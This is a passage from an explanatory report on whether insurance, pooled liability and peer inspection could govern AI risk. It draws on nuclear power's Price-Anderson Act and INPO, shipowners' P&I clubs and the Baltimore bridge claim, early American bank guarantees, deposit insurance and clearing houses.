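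Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers can manage some AI risks. Crashes of self-driving cars are frequent enough to study and hard to hide. Insurers have also sold narrow guarantees of a model's performance for years. Many AI failures are accidents, which should be easier to predict than the tactics of an intelligent attacker, though Schwarcz and Wolff think rapid changes in the technology will cancel much of this advantage. They want regulators to require incident reports, audits and tests instead of waiting for insurers to do so.

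Trout, who works for the AI insurer AIUC, replies that every new risk begins without data on losses, and that data on AI is unusually cheap for insurers to acquire. They can attack a copy of a chatbot thousands of times, while they can't deliberately cause an accident at a nuclear plant. He agrees that the industry needs public help, including laws that make companies disclose their safeguards. The disagreement is mainly about whether testing can replace a long record of claims.

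### How common the benefit is

The argument about cyber insurance is part of an older one about whether private insurers can regulate conduct better than governments. Ben-Shahar and Logue contend that they can, and sometimes do, because insurers have more information and competition rewards those that find cheap ways to prevent losses. Insurers can also pay for precautions that mostly benefit other people. For example, a hidden tracking device in one car deters thieves from stealing others, because they can't tell which cars have one. Owners buy too few of these devices on their own, and insurers often offer a 20% discount to those who install one.

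The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers' oversight often reduces losses. Trout notes that such sceptics cite underpricing and hidden information, as well as insurers that failed to cooperate or encouraged box-ticking. Schwarcz also co-wrote the criticism of cyber insurance with Wolff, so that criticism and the general one are not wholly independent.

Much of the dispute depends on what insurance is compared with. Supporters can point out that customers whose insurer checks on them are safer than those whose insurer does not, but sceptics can reply that the customers who are checked may still be no safer than they would be without insurance.

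The fuel-tank and car studies show that insurers can reduce moral hazard, which the sceptics do not deny. They do not show that people with insurance are safer than they would be without it, because every station in the fuel-tank study had some kind of cover and the car study compares insured drivers with themselves.

There is some reason to think the tank insurers did better than that. Yin and colleagues note that a serious leak could easily cost more than all the profits a small station would ever make. An uninsured owner could therefore have been unable to pay a court judgment, whereas an insurer would have to pay up to $1 million of the damage. This argument is theoretical, because nobody observed the uninsured stations.

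Ben-Shahar and Logue cite evidence that workplace injuries fell, especially at larger firms, when insurers based premiums on past claims. A small employer has so few accidents that its record is a poor measure of its safety. Trout reports that injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, after states made employers liable for injuries at work and insurers sent inspectors into factories. That figure has no comparison group, and machinery and working practices might have improved without the inspectors.

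### How insurers can test AI systems

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers test an AI system before covering it, in addition to asking about the company's safeguards and its staff's knowledge of AI. They suggest performance evaluations, which measure how often the system does its task correctly, and red teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave. For some systems they also suggest chaos testing, in which testers deliberately break a component to see whether the rest still works.

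The insurer could then use the scores to set the premium. Suppose testers ask the retailer's chatbot 2,000 questions about refunds and it invents a refund policy in ten answers, an error rate of 0.5%. If the chatbot answers 100,000 such questions a year and each such error costs the retailer $40 on average, the expected annual loss is $20,000. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would reduce the expected loss to $4,000, and the insurer could offer a discount for that improvement without waiting years for claims data.

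The estimate is rough even if the test questions resemble those that customers ask. Ten errors in 2,000 answers are consistent with a true rate from about 0.24% to 0.92%, so the expected loss could be between about $10,000 and $37,000. Rare failures are even harder to estimate. If a system made a disastrous mistake in 0.15% of cases, there would be a 5% chance that a test with 2,000 questions found none. The cost per error also has to come from another source, because a test cannot reveal what a court would award.

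A score can become outdated as soon as the provider updates the model. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to repeat the evaluations and red teaming while the policy is in force, and to help customers fix what they find. Insurers would begin with rapid audits and later partner with cloud companies and model providers, which could help monitor customers' controls. After a serious incident, insurers could require a technical report on its causes before settling a large claim. Insurers that ran the same tests on many customers might also notice that several chatbots had become worse on the same day, a pattern no single deployer could see.

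Insurers' oversight of AI is still mostly a proposal. AIUC already ties its cover to an audit, but Leung and colleagues found in their survey that no insurer had published the loss history of its AI products, so there is no public evidence yet that companies with tested systems have fewer or smaller losses than others. Even if an insurer reported such a difference, the tests might not be the cause, because careful companies might be more willing to take them, as safer drivers were more willing to accept tracking.

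### What separates the successes from the failures

Fuel-tank insurers could base their prices on facts that were easy to verify and owners could change, such as a tank's age and whether it had two walls. Cyber insurers mostly based theirs on a company's revenue and industry, which its security team can't change. For AI, test scores might be more useful than revenue, provided insurers repeat the tests often enough.

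The saving on the premium also has to exceed the cost of the precaution. For the tank owner, a saving of $3,300 justified a cost of $2,700. A deployer that pays $5,000 a year for its AI cover would not spend $8,000 checking its chatbot to get a 10% discount. Risk-rated premiums may therefore have little effect on small deployers unless the precautions are very cheap or the insurer makes them a condition of cover.

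Michigan's owners also had to have insurance and had lost the cheap alternative, whereas companies that bought cyber insurance could switch to an insurer that asked fewer questions. A pool that was the only source of cover could more easily insist on inspections, although its members would own it and might not want them.

Insurers learned about tank leaks because owners had to report them within a day and inspectors examined the ground whenever an owner removed a tank. By contrast, many cyber incidents stayed secret, and Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same of AI failures with no visible physical effect. Better inspections would help less if companies could hide the failures inspectors missed.

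The successful examples all concern accidents that happen independently of one another. A new tank at one station prevents a leak there, regardless of what happens at other stations. But a single cyberattack could reach thousands of customers through the same operating system or cloud provider, and many cyber insurers responded to this possibility by excluding some catastrophic risks and strictly limiting how much cover they sold.

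## Shared liability and peer inspection in nuclear power

American nuclear operators share the cost of a serious accident at any of their reactors, and they inspect one another's plants. Congress arranged the cost-sharing through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now runs until the end of 2065. The operators set up the inspections themselves after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. Several proposals for AI copy parts of this system.

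In the 1950s electric utilities were reluctant to build reactors because one accident could bankrupt them. Insurers formed a pool that offered $60 million of liability cover, when no other American industry could buy more than $15 million, as Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues explain in *The Price-Anderson Act* (2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. Congress promised another $500 million of public money and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million. From 1975 it replaced the public money with the operators' promise to pay for one another's accidents.

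### An accident under the Price-Anderson Act

Suppose an accident at a plant with one reactor does $6 billion of damage to nearby homes and businesses. The operator's insurance covers the claims even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident. After a severe release of radiation, the operator also gives up most of its legal defences, so victims have to show that the radiation harmed them, but not that anyone was careless.

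The first $500 million comes from the plant's liability policy. Operators then split the remaining $5.5 billion equally across the 95 reactors in the scheme, which makes the retrospective premium $57.9 million per reactor. The operator that had the accident pays the same amount per reactor as the others. No operator has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so the money would arrive in three instalments.

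According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, an operator can currently owe at most about $158 million per reactor for one accident ($158,026,000 in the Federal Register (2023)), plus a surcharge of up to 5% if that is not enough.

| Source of money | Calculation | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability policy for the site | | $0.50 billion | $0.50 billion |
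| Retrospective premiums | 95 × $158.0 million | $15.01 billion | $15.51 billion |
| Surcharge | 95 × $7.9 million | $0.75 billion | $16.26 billion |
| Further compensation | Congress decides | No set amount | |

An accident that did $40 billion of damage would therefore leave Congress to deal with about $23.7 billion in uncovered damage. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that the law does not specify where that money would come from. The yearly limit also means the scheme can collect only about $2.3 billion annually, so victims could wait until the seventh year for the last of the $15 billion.

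No accident has yet cost more than the site's own insurance policy covered. At Three Mile Island, insurers had $140 million available and eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs. Their adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses during the emergency. The court cases lasted until 2003.

The retrospective premiums are thus untested, and some operators might not be able to pay them. A company with 20 reactors could owe $494 million in a single year, but American Nuclear Insurers, the insurers' pool that would collect the money, will advance only up to $30 million to cover missed payments after one accident. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 study by Congress's auditors, examined the insurance rules for reactors owned by limited liability companies, whose parent companies do not normally have to pay their debts.

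Apart from specialist nuclear insurance, all property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents, so none provides silent cover (cover for a risk the policy doesn't mention). Insurers' AI exclusions are similar, but no compulsory insurance replaces the cover they remove.

### A reason to watch the neighbours

Like equal shares in a mutual, retrospective premiums give an operator little reason to make its own reactor safer. Suppose every reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident large enough to use up all the premiums. With 95 reactors, an operator has about a 0.95% chance each year of owing the full premiums, and would expect to pay about $1.5 million a year per reactor it owns. Only about $16,000 of this comes from the risk at any one reactor. An operator that halved the risk at its only reactor would save $8,000 a year, but it would save $750,000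 if all the operators did the same.

But an operator also risks large losses of its own in an accident. The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, many times what the public received, and the damaged reactor never ran again. The year before the accident, the Supreme Court upheld the Price-Anderson Act in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*. It rejected the argument that the liability cap would make operators irresponsible, partly because the utility itself would probably suffer the largest loss.

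An operator therefore has reason to care about safety at other companies' plants as well as its own. An operator acting alone has much more difficulty improving safety at those other plants, because it has no right to enter their control rooms.

### Who insures and who inspects

Four organisations divide the work:

| Organisation | Who controls it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) | Insurance companies, 23 of them in 2019 | Insures operators against claims from the public and would collect retrospective premiums |
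| Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) | The operators, as a mutual | Insures damage to the plants, decontamination and losses from long outages |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | The operators, who fund it | Inspects and grades plants, and circulates lessons from failures |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | The federal government | Licenses and inspects reactors, and can order them to shut down |

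ANI cannot price accidents from past claims because there have been so few. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, its underwriters rely on judgement. They consider the reactor's type, power, containment and location, with size and location usually mattering most. They then add a credit or charge based on how the reactor's record compares with those of other reactors, including its radioactive releases and its performance under federal regulation.

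In 2025 the average liability premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time and sells its electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour earns about that much in a day. A discount on the premium is therefore very unlikely to be the reason an operator spends millions on safety.

Operators can also get much of their premium back. ANI puts about 75% of it in a reserve for claims and returns part of the reserve after ten years. The refund depends on claims across the whole industry, so one operator's losses reduce the others' refunds. In 2018 operators received 92% of what they had paid into the reserve in 2008, but the refund for premiums paid in 1989 was 21.5%.

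Private insurers have not become much more willing to cover nuclear accidents as they have gained experience. The limit on their cover rose from $60 million in 1957 to $450 million in 2017, but it fell from $546 million to $450 million when both are measured in 2019 dollars. Nearly all the growth in protection came from the operators' promise to pay. Insurers have at least been steady. They raised the limit soon after Three Mile Island, and they kept selling cover in the mid-1980s, when many other businesses could hardly buy liability insurance at any price.

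NEIL, the operators' own mutual, was founded in 1980 and is the only insurer that provides the $1.06 billion of on-site cover the NRC requires at each reactor site. If its losses are large, it can charge members up to ten times their annual premium. In 2019 it also reinsured 27.1% of ANI's liability risk, so the operators collectively carried part of the risk they had insured with outside companies.

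A mutual may still have to pay for a member's misjudgement. In 2009 the owner of the Crystal River plant in Florida cut into the reactor's containment building to replace equipment, and the concrete cracked. The public suffered no radiation injury, but the plant never reopened, and NEIL paid $835 million, partly with other members' money.

### How a grade becomes pressure

INPO began work in December 1979, after a presidential commission on Three Mile Island criticised the industry for sharing its experience poorly. The operators at the Pennsylvania plant had faced a stuck valve much like one that had caused trouble at a similar reactor in Ohio 18 months before. INPO's first chief executive, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral who had been the first commander of the nuclear submarine *Nautilus*.

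About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for a couple of weeks. The team includes staff from other operators, who know what good work in a control room or a maintenance shop looks like. They watch people do their jobs and check equipment and records. INPO then gives the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 4, which indicates significant problems with how the plant operates.

Joseph Rees studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the belief among nuclear executives that another serious accident at any plant could end nuclear power across the country. A utility with an excellent plant could therefore lose it because of another utility's carelessness. Rees describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives the grades of every utility by name. Engineers had often known about a plant's problems for years, but now the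 chief executive, who controlled the budget, had to sit among peers who knew about them too.

NEIL also takes the grades into account when it sets premiums, and it requires its members to belong to INPO. An operator that left INPO would lose its source of the on-site insurance that the law requires, and might be unable to run its reactors lawfully. That threat is a much stronger incentive than a premium discount, although no operator has tested it.

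Even so, peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and its owner, Philadelphia Electric, had done little in response. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then pressed the company's directors to replace its management, and the two most senior executives left in 1988. Rees concludes that INPO works partly because the NRC backs it with powers that INPO lacks.

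John Gudgel's doctoral thesis, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), gives more attention to the insurers. He treats them as private regulators and compares nuclear power with cybersecurity in health care. His work and Rees's explain well how insurers and inspection bodies influence operators, but both rely mainly on case histories, which cannot show how many accidents would have happened without these organizations.

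### The safety record

American reactors have become much more reliable. In 1980 they produced about 56% of the electricity they would have produced at full power all year. That figure was 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000, and it has mostly been above 90% since. The typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns for every 7,000 hours of operation in 1980. By the early 1990s it had one or two, and since about 2000 most reactors have had none in a normal year. These shutdowns are a useful indicator of safety because each one means that something went wrong and put stress on the plant.

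Recent federal ratings are good too. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* states that 90 of 95 reactors were in the NRC's highest performance category for 2025. The other five each had one or two problems of low safety significance to resolve.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from INPO and the insurers. Almost every American operator joined INPO at the start, so there is no group of similar plants outside it to compare with. The NRC also reformed itself after Three Mile Island and created a separate enforcement office. Operators gained decades of experience, and some of the worst plants closed, as Michigan's leakier petrol stations did.

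Shutdowns fell most in the 1980s, so later changes cannot explain the early gains. The NRC introduced its current oversight process only in 2000, to replace one described in NRC records as inconsistent and overly subjective, and the large mergers and sales of reactors also came later. But INPO and the NRC's post-accident reforms began at almost the same time, and their effects cannot be separated using national figures.

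There is better evidence about the later gains, and it favours deregulation and consolidation as the cause instead. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), compared reactors sold into competitive electricity markets with those that stayed under traditional regulation. They attributed a rise of about 10% in operating performance to the two changes. Catherine Hausman, in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), found that safety did not get worse at the reactors that changed hands and improved on some measures. A company that owns many reactors can move good managers and procedures between them, which is some of what INPO does across the industry.

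None of these measures directly shows how likely a catastrophe is. The United States has had roughly 4,500 reactor-years of operation since Three Mile Island without another meltdown. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record is consistent with a true rate as high as one meltdown per 1,500 reactor-years, or about one every 16 years for 95 reactors. Engineers' models give much lower estimates, but the record alone cannot confirm them.

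Peer inspection probably helped reactors run better in the 1980s, when there were few other explanations for the improvement besides NRC regulation. The evidence that pooled liability helped is much weaker. Congress introduced retrospective premiums four years before Three Mile Island, but operators set up no common inspections until the accident frightened them.

### Secret grades and capped liability

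INPO doesn't publish its grades, and it usually leaves out a plant's name when it circulates lessons from that plant. Supporters argue that staff speak more openly to inspectors if their words won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. But secrecy also prevents neighbours and investors from learning which plants INPO considers badly run, and researchers from checking whether poor grades predict accidents. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily.

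Critics also regard the liability cap as a subsidy, because operators do not pay for insurance against damage beyond $16.3 billion. That risk falls on the people who would suffer the damage or the taxpayers who would compensate them. Anthony and Catherine Heyes estimated in 1998 that the subsidy was worth $2.3 million a year per reactor. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. The estimates differ so much because each depends on the probability of an accident that has never happened in the United States.

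Three reactors at Fukushima, Japan, released radiation in 2011, and damage to the public has exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar accident at three American reactors would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion, because operators could owe a full set of retrospective premiums for each of the three. Operators would owe nearly $500 million for every reactor in the country, and the total would cover only about half of damage on Fukushima's scale.

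INPO's inspections also missed or failed to correct some serious dangers. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the cooling water. Engineers had already found cracks in the same kind of part at other plants, and the NRC had let the operator postpone an inspection for several weeks. An NRC task force concluded that the agency, the operator and the industry had all failed to learn enough from earlier leaks. INPO had been set up more than 20 years earlier to spread such lessons.

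The lapse at Davis-Besse shows that two sets of inspectors can overlook the same problem when both trust the operator's account of it. It does not prove that the system is useless, since the system may have prevented other lapses that nobody heard about.

The balance between those inspectors is now changing. In March 2026 the NRC voted for changes that, with others already made or proposed, will cut its routine inspection hours by 38%, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. That would reduce the requirement at each site from about 2,012 hours a year to roughly 1,250. The agency says better performance by operators justifies the change.

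In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, a CNN report published before the vote, Nilsen (2026) quotes critics who feared that the industry would end up policing itself. An NRC employee told her that federal inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed, but did not expect the cuts to cause another major accident. Allison Macfarlane, a former head of the NRC, pointed to Japan, where the authorities had let Fukushima's owner inspect itself and overlook safety problems.

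If safety stays high with fewer federal inspections, that would be evidence that INPO and the operators can do more of the work alone. But the public would have to judge whether safety had stayed high partly from the NRC's ratings, which will be based on fewer hours of inspection, while INPO's grades remain secret.

### Nuclear operators and AI companies

Several conditions helped the nuclear system work, and AI companies share only some of them:

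| Condition | Nuclear operators | AI model providers | AI deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few members with similar technology | Yes | Largely | No, except within some industries |
| One member's disaster threatens all the others | Strongly | Partly | Rarely |
| A regulator can stop a member from operating | Yes | No comparable American licence | Only in some licensed industries |
| Members compete little with one another | Mostly true in 1979 | No | Varies |
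| Most members can still pay after one fails | Probably | Only if the fault is not shared | No, if the failed model is shared |

Model providers are closest to nuclear operators in number, and inspectors could visit the three largest often and in depth. But with only three members, each would have to promise far more money, $5 billion, to match the $15 billion that nuclear operators could raise. Each would also bear a third of the pooled cost of its own accidents, compared with 1/95 for a one-reactor operator, so it would have a stronger reason to be careful.

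Rivalry between providers is a greater obstacle. In 1979 most electric utilities served separate territories, so one utility lost little by showing another how it ran a reactor. An AI company that let a competitor's engineers inspect it might reveal how it trains its next model. An inspection body could employ its own experts, but it would lose some of the peer pressure that Rees considered so important. Providers also have less reason to see themselves as hostages of one another, because customers who lose trust in one company's model can switch to another's. A disaster that turned the public against all advanced AI would change that, as Trout expects, but waiting for one would repeat the nuclear industry's experience at Three Mile Island.

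Deployers resemble nuclear plant operators even less. A retailer's refund chatbot and a bank's loan-screening system have little in common that a travelling team could inspect, and a false promise by the retailer's chatbot will not close the bank. The comparison works better within a licensed industry. Hospitals that use AI to read scans could lend one another radiologists as inspectors, and each would suffer if patients stopped trusting such systems. Health regulators could also step in when a hospital ignored its peers, much as the NRC did at Peach Bottom.

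A law modelled on Price-Anderson would also have to decide who pays. Making the operator's insurance pay every nuclear claim works well because the operator runs the plant. Trout likewise finds that insurers regulate conduct best when liability falls on one party. But the provider and deployer of an AI system share control over it, so if only one had to pay, the other would have less reason to take care, whether in testing updates (the provider) or supervising the chatbot (the deployer).

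Retrospective premiums depend on members still earning money after an accident. Nuclear operators can't fully count on this. After Fukushima, Japan shut down its undamaged reactors as well, and none of them ran for nearly two years from September 2013. A similar order in the United States would cut off operators' income just as their payments fell due. Companies that deploy the same AI model could lose their income without any order, because the failure that made the premiums due would already have stopped their systems.

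## Pooling among ships, banks and clearing houses

American nuclear operators have never had to pay for an accident at another company's reactor. Shipowners, bankers and energy traders have paid for other companies' failures, so their pools offer better evidence of what happens when members have to pay. Failures also spread differently in the three industries. A ship that hits a bridge does not make other ships more likely to sink, but a bank that collapses can frighten depositors at other banks, and a trader who defaults can leave the other parties to his trades unpaid.

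### Shipowners' clubs

A Protection and Indemnity (P&I) club is a mutual that insures shipowners against claims by other people, for example over oil spills, injured crew and damaged piers. Twelve clubs form the International Group, which covers about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to the American Club, one of its members. Clubs have pooled their largest claims since 1899.

A club's rules normally require each ship to hold a certificate from a classification society, a body that inspects ships' structure and machinery. Clubs usually also send their own surveyor to inspect an older ship before admitting it. If the surveyor finds corroded hatch covers, the club can turn the ship away, or admit it on condition that the owner repairs them by a set date. It can also end the cover of an owner who fails to pay or lets the ship lose its certificate. Losing cover is serious because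 international conventions require larger ships to carry proof of insurance, and ports can refuse a ship without it.

Nobody has measured well how many accidents these checks prevent. Few ships trade outside the Group, and some of them do so because a club refused them, so they would probably have more accidents than ships in the Group even if the surveys prevented none.

Each club pays the first $10 million of a claim itself. According to the American Club, the clubs divide the part from $10 million to $50 million by a formula based on each club's tonnage, premiums and past claims. The club that brings the claim pays 7.5% of the part from $50 million to $100 million, and all the clubs share the rest by tonnage. On a $100 million claim, that club would pay $13.75 million alone, plus its share of the other $86.25 million. It therefore has much more reason to choose its members carefully than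 it would if all twelve clubs split every claim equally.

A club could still attract owners with low premiums and leave the other clubs to pay part of the large claims that followed, so the clubs have agreed to limit this. The International Group of P&I Clubs' *International Group Agreement 1985* (1985) argues that the pool depends on goodwill, which unrestrained discounts to attract new members would put at risk. The Group's *International Group Agreement 2023* (2023) keeps the principle but says that a restriction on an owner's new rate should normally last only one year. The agreement makes underpricing less likely but also weakens competition for shipowners' business.

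### The Baltimore bridge claim

On 26 March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost power as it left Baltimore and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six construction workers. Rosanes (2026) reports in *MV Dali pushes P&I market into uncharted overspill territory* that by September 2026 the clubs had reserved over $2.8 billion for the claim, the largest in their history.

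The table compares the current layers, from Gard's *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year* (2025), with how a $2.8 billion claim from the *Dali*'s policy year divides. The upper limits were lower that year because the International Group of P&I Clubs had bought ordinary reinsurance only up to $2.1 billion.

| Who pays | Layer in 2026/27 | Share of the *Dali* claim |
|---|---|---|
| The ship's own club | First $10 million | $10 million |
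| All twelve clubs, through the pool | $10 million to $100 million | $90 million |
| Reinsurers, with a part kept by the clubs' captive | $100 million to $2.35 billion | $2 billion |
| Reinsurers of the "collective overspill" | $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | $700 million |
| The clubs, which can charge shipowners an extra call | Above $3.35 billion | Nothing so far |

The *Dali*'s owner and manager first settled with the US government for $102 million. That payment was enough to use up the clubs' first two layers, according to Insurance Day's *Dali’s $100m-plus settlement with Department of Justice is fully insured, owners confirm*. The owner and manager then agreed to pay the bridge's insurer $350 million, according to The Maritime Executive's *Insurer Pays Out $350M to Dali’s Owner/Operator Before Trial Starts*. The largest settlement, with the state of Maryland, was for $2.25 billion.

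The bridge collapse might have cost the insurers a small fraction of $2.8 billion, depending on how a judge read one statute. gCaptain's *Record $2.25 Billion Settlement Reached in Baltimore Key Bridge Collapse Case* explains that the companies had asked a court to cap their liability at about $43.7 million, under an 1851 law that lets shipowners limit it to the value of the ship after the accident. They settled a few weeks before the trial on that question. Anyone who tried to estimate the largest possible AI claim would likewise have to predict how a judge would read the law.

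Most of the money for the *Dali* claim came from outside the clubs. The clubs own an insurer called Hydra, which in 2024/25 bore the first $107.1 million of the year's losses in one part of the reinsurance. Together, the clubs and Hydra would bear at most about $207 million of the claim, or 7%. A mutual that had to raise the whole sum from its own members would be much weaker.

Reinsurers may not pay promptly, however. Rosanes reports that one at first refused to pay $180 million of the overspill cover, and that the clubs advanced the money until it agreed to pay. They could do this because they had large savings. Gallagher's *P&I Mid-Year Review 2026* (2026) puts these at about $6.8 billion and forecasts that the *Dali* claim will grow further. About $300 million of the overspill cover remains.

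If that ran out, each club could pay its share from savings or charge its members an overspill call. Lockton's *Baltimore bridge collapse* gives the limit on such calls as 2.5% of the property-damage liability that a 1976 convention sets for each ship. For a ship the size of the *Dali*, that is roughly $400,000, whereas an American nuclear operator could owe $158 million per reactor. Even so, the American Club estimates that the whole structure could raise about $8 billion for one claim, because tens of thousands of ships would contribute.

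Owners of container ships have also started to pay more for reinsurance. According to Gard's figures, the charge for these ships rose 15% for 2026/27, while it stayed level or fell for every other type of ship. A container ship of 95,000 gross tons, about the size of the *Dali*, now pays around $97,000 a year, about $13,000 more than before. The charge depends on the ship's type and size, so owners of well-maintained container ships pay the increase too.

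Federal prosecutors allege that the *Dali*'s managers knowingly ran it with unsafe modifications, including a fuel pump that would not restart by itself after a blackout. If the prosecutors are right, neither the club's checks nor the classification society's prevented a dangerous practice on a ship that both had accepted.

The accident also harmed people whom the pool does not have to pay. In August 2026 a judge dismissed most of the remaining claims for purely economic losses. Simpson (2026), in *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*, explains that under a 1927 Supreme Court decision a business can recover such losses only if the accident damaged its own property. Longshoremen who lost work and exporters who lost business while the port was shut had no claim under this rule. A similar rule for AI would leave much of the damage from a cascade uncompensated,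 since a company whose supplier's agent fails may lose sales without any damage to its property.

The clubs' reinsurers are much more cautious about correlated losses than about single disasters. They will ordinarily pay for any number of large accidents in a year, each up to the full limit. But for losses caused by malicious cyberattacks or a pandemic, they have capped the total they will pay each year for the parts of claims above $750 million. The International Group says the clubs would pool any shortfall among themselves. If one piece of malicious software disabled many ships at once, shipowners would therefore have to bear any losses beyond the reinsurers' annual cap.

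### State bank guarantees before the Civil War

American banks in the early nineteenth century issued their own paper money, which could become worthless if the issuing bank failed. Six states set up schemes to protect the people who held it. The FDIC, which insures American bank deposits today, groups these schemes by how they raised money. New York, Vermont and Michigan collected regular payments from banks into a fund. Indiana had no fund, and its surviving banks had to pay a failed member's debts directly. Ohio and Iowa also made surviving banks pay, but kept a fund so that creditors could be paid at once while those banks raised the money.

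| State and period | Members at the peak | Who could restrain a risky bank | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1829–1866 | More than 90 | State officials with limited powers | Eleven failures in 1840–42 exhausted the fund |
| Vermont, 1831–1866 | Around a dozen | State officials with limited powers | Stronger banks left and the fund ran short |
| Michigan, 1836–1842 | Dozens | State officials with limited powers | Collapsed after the panic of 1837 |
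| Indiana, 1834–1866 | About 20 | A board on which every member sat | No member failed |
| Ohio, 1845–1866 | About 40 | A board chosen by the members | Members supported one another through the panic of 1857 |
| Iowa, 1858–1866 | About 15 | A board chosen by the members | Never faced a panic as severe as that of 1857 |

*Is Deposit Insurance Necessary?* (Calomiris, 1990) concludes that schemes succeeded when banks regulated themselves and mutual liability made that regulation credible, and that compulsory state schemes did not succeed. Suppose ten banks guarantee one another and one fails, owing $900,000 more than it owns. Each of the other nine must immediately pay $100,000, so their directors have a strong reason to look out for reckless lending by other members. In Indiana, they could act on what they found through a board with the power to examine a member's books, limit its lending and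 close it.

A New York bank paid half of one per cent of its capital into the fund each year, up to a maximum, regardless of how other banks behaved. It therefore had less to gain from monitoring them, and it had no power to restrain them. Michigan's fund had a more basic problem, because the panic began before the banks had paid much in.

More than half of Indiana's uninsured banks failed in the panic of 1854–55, while no member of the state's mutual insurance scheme failed then or in the panic of 1857. When a panic began, members could lend to one another, and each had good reason to keep other solvent members open.

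The comparison with uninsured banks somewhat overstates the scheme's success. Many of those banks had backed their paper money with state bonds, and they failed when the bonds lost value. Indiana also limited the number of members, so each had a profitable business to protect and might have been cautious even without the guarantee. Ohio's larger scheme suggests that such a guarantee can work with about 40 members, but no state tried one with hundreds.

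All six schemes had disappeared by the end of the 1860s. The mutual ones ended because Congress put a heavy tax on state banks' paper money and most banks switched to federal charters, not because those schemes failed to pay.

Eight states tried deposit insurance again in the early twentieth century, and those schemes had ended by around 1930. Calomiris and Jaremski studied this second group and found that insured banks took more risk and competed aggressively for the deposits of uninsured banks nearby. Farm prices were high during the First World War, so the extra risk looked harmless. When prices fell, the insured systems collapsed with especially high losses. The insurance had encouraged the banks to lend more, and they had all lent to farmers who depended on the same prices, much as many deployers depend on the same AI model.

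### Deposit insurance and bank runs

Unlike most insurance, deposit insurance can prevent a loss by promising to pay for it. For example, a bank that owes its depositors $100 million is solvent if it has $15 million in cash and loans that will bring in $95 million if borrowers repay them on schedule. But if the bank had to sell the loans at once, it would get only $70 million. If all the depositors demanded their money together, they could collect only $85 million, and the last in the queue would lose everything. Each depositor therefore has a reason to withdraw their money if the others might, even though the bank would stay solvent if nobody did.

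A depositor with reliable insurance has no reason to join a run on the bank, so the bank stays open and the insurer pays nothing. Nine insured American banks failed in 1934, the first year of federal deposit insurance, compared with more than 9,000 banks over the previous four years. Insurance was only part of the reason, because the government had also closed the weakest banks and put new capital into others. But uninsured depositors can still start a run, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in March 2023. Around 94% of the bank's deposits were above the insured limit or otherwise uninsured, and customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day.

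The same protection removes depositors' reason to avoid a reckless bank. *Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?* (Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache, 2002) compared 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 to see which effect was stronger, and found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely. The increase was larger where governments had freed banks to set their own interest rates and where institutions were weak. A bank with that freedom can offer high rates to attract insured deposits and lend the money to risky borrowers, and a weak regulator may not stop it.

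The damage also tended to be greater where the insurance covered more, where the scheme had money in a fund, and where the government ran it. The last two findings fit the American record, in which the mutual guarantees did better than the state funds. These findings do not prove that funds cause crises, because governments may set up generous schemes when they already expect trouble.

The effect of deposit insurance also depends on the period. Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Zhu later studied banks in 96 countries around the financial crisis of 2008. Before the crisis, banks were riskier in countries with generous insurance, but during it, banks were safer in countries that had deposit insurance. The harm outweighed the benefit over the whole period, though good supervision reduced the harm. Overall, the evidence suggests that insurance makes panics less damaging, but that insured banks take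 more risk between panics unless someone supervises them.

A promise to repay deposits can stop a bank run, because depositors who expect to get their money back have less reason to withdraw it. A pool for AI deployers would lack most of this benefit, because a promise to cover losses would not stop a faulty model update.

### How a clearing house absorbs a default

A clearing house stands between the two sides of a financial contract. If a power company agrees to sell electricity to a factory next year at €40 per megawatt-hour, the clearing house buys from the company and sells to the factory. If the power company defaults, the factory still has its contract at €40. The clearing house must find another seller and pay any difference in price.

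A clearing house protects itself first with margin, which is money or other collateral that each member deposits to cover its likely losses. If prices move against a member, the clearing house demands more margin, sometimes within the day. Members also pay into a shared default fund, which covers losses beyond a defaulter's own deposits.

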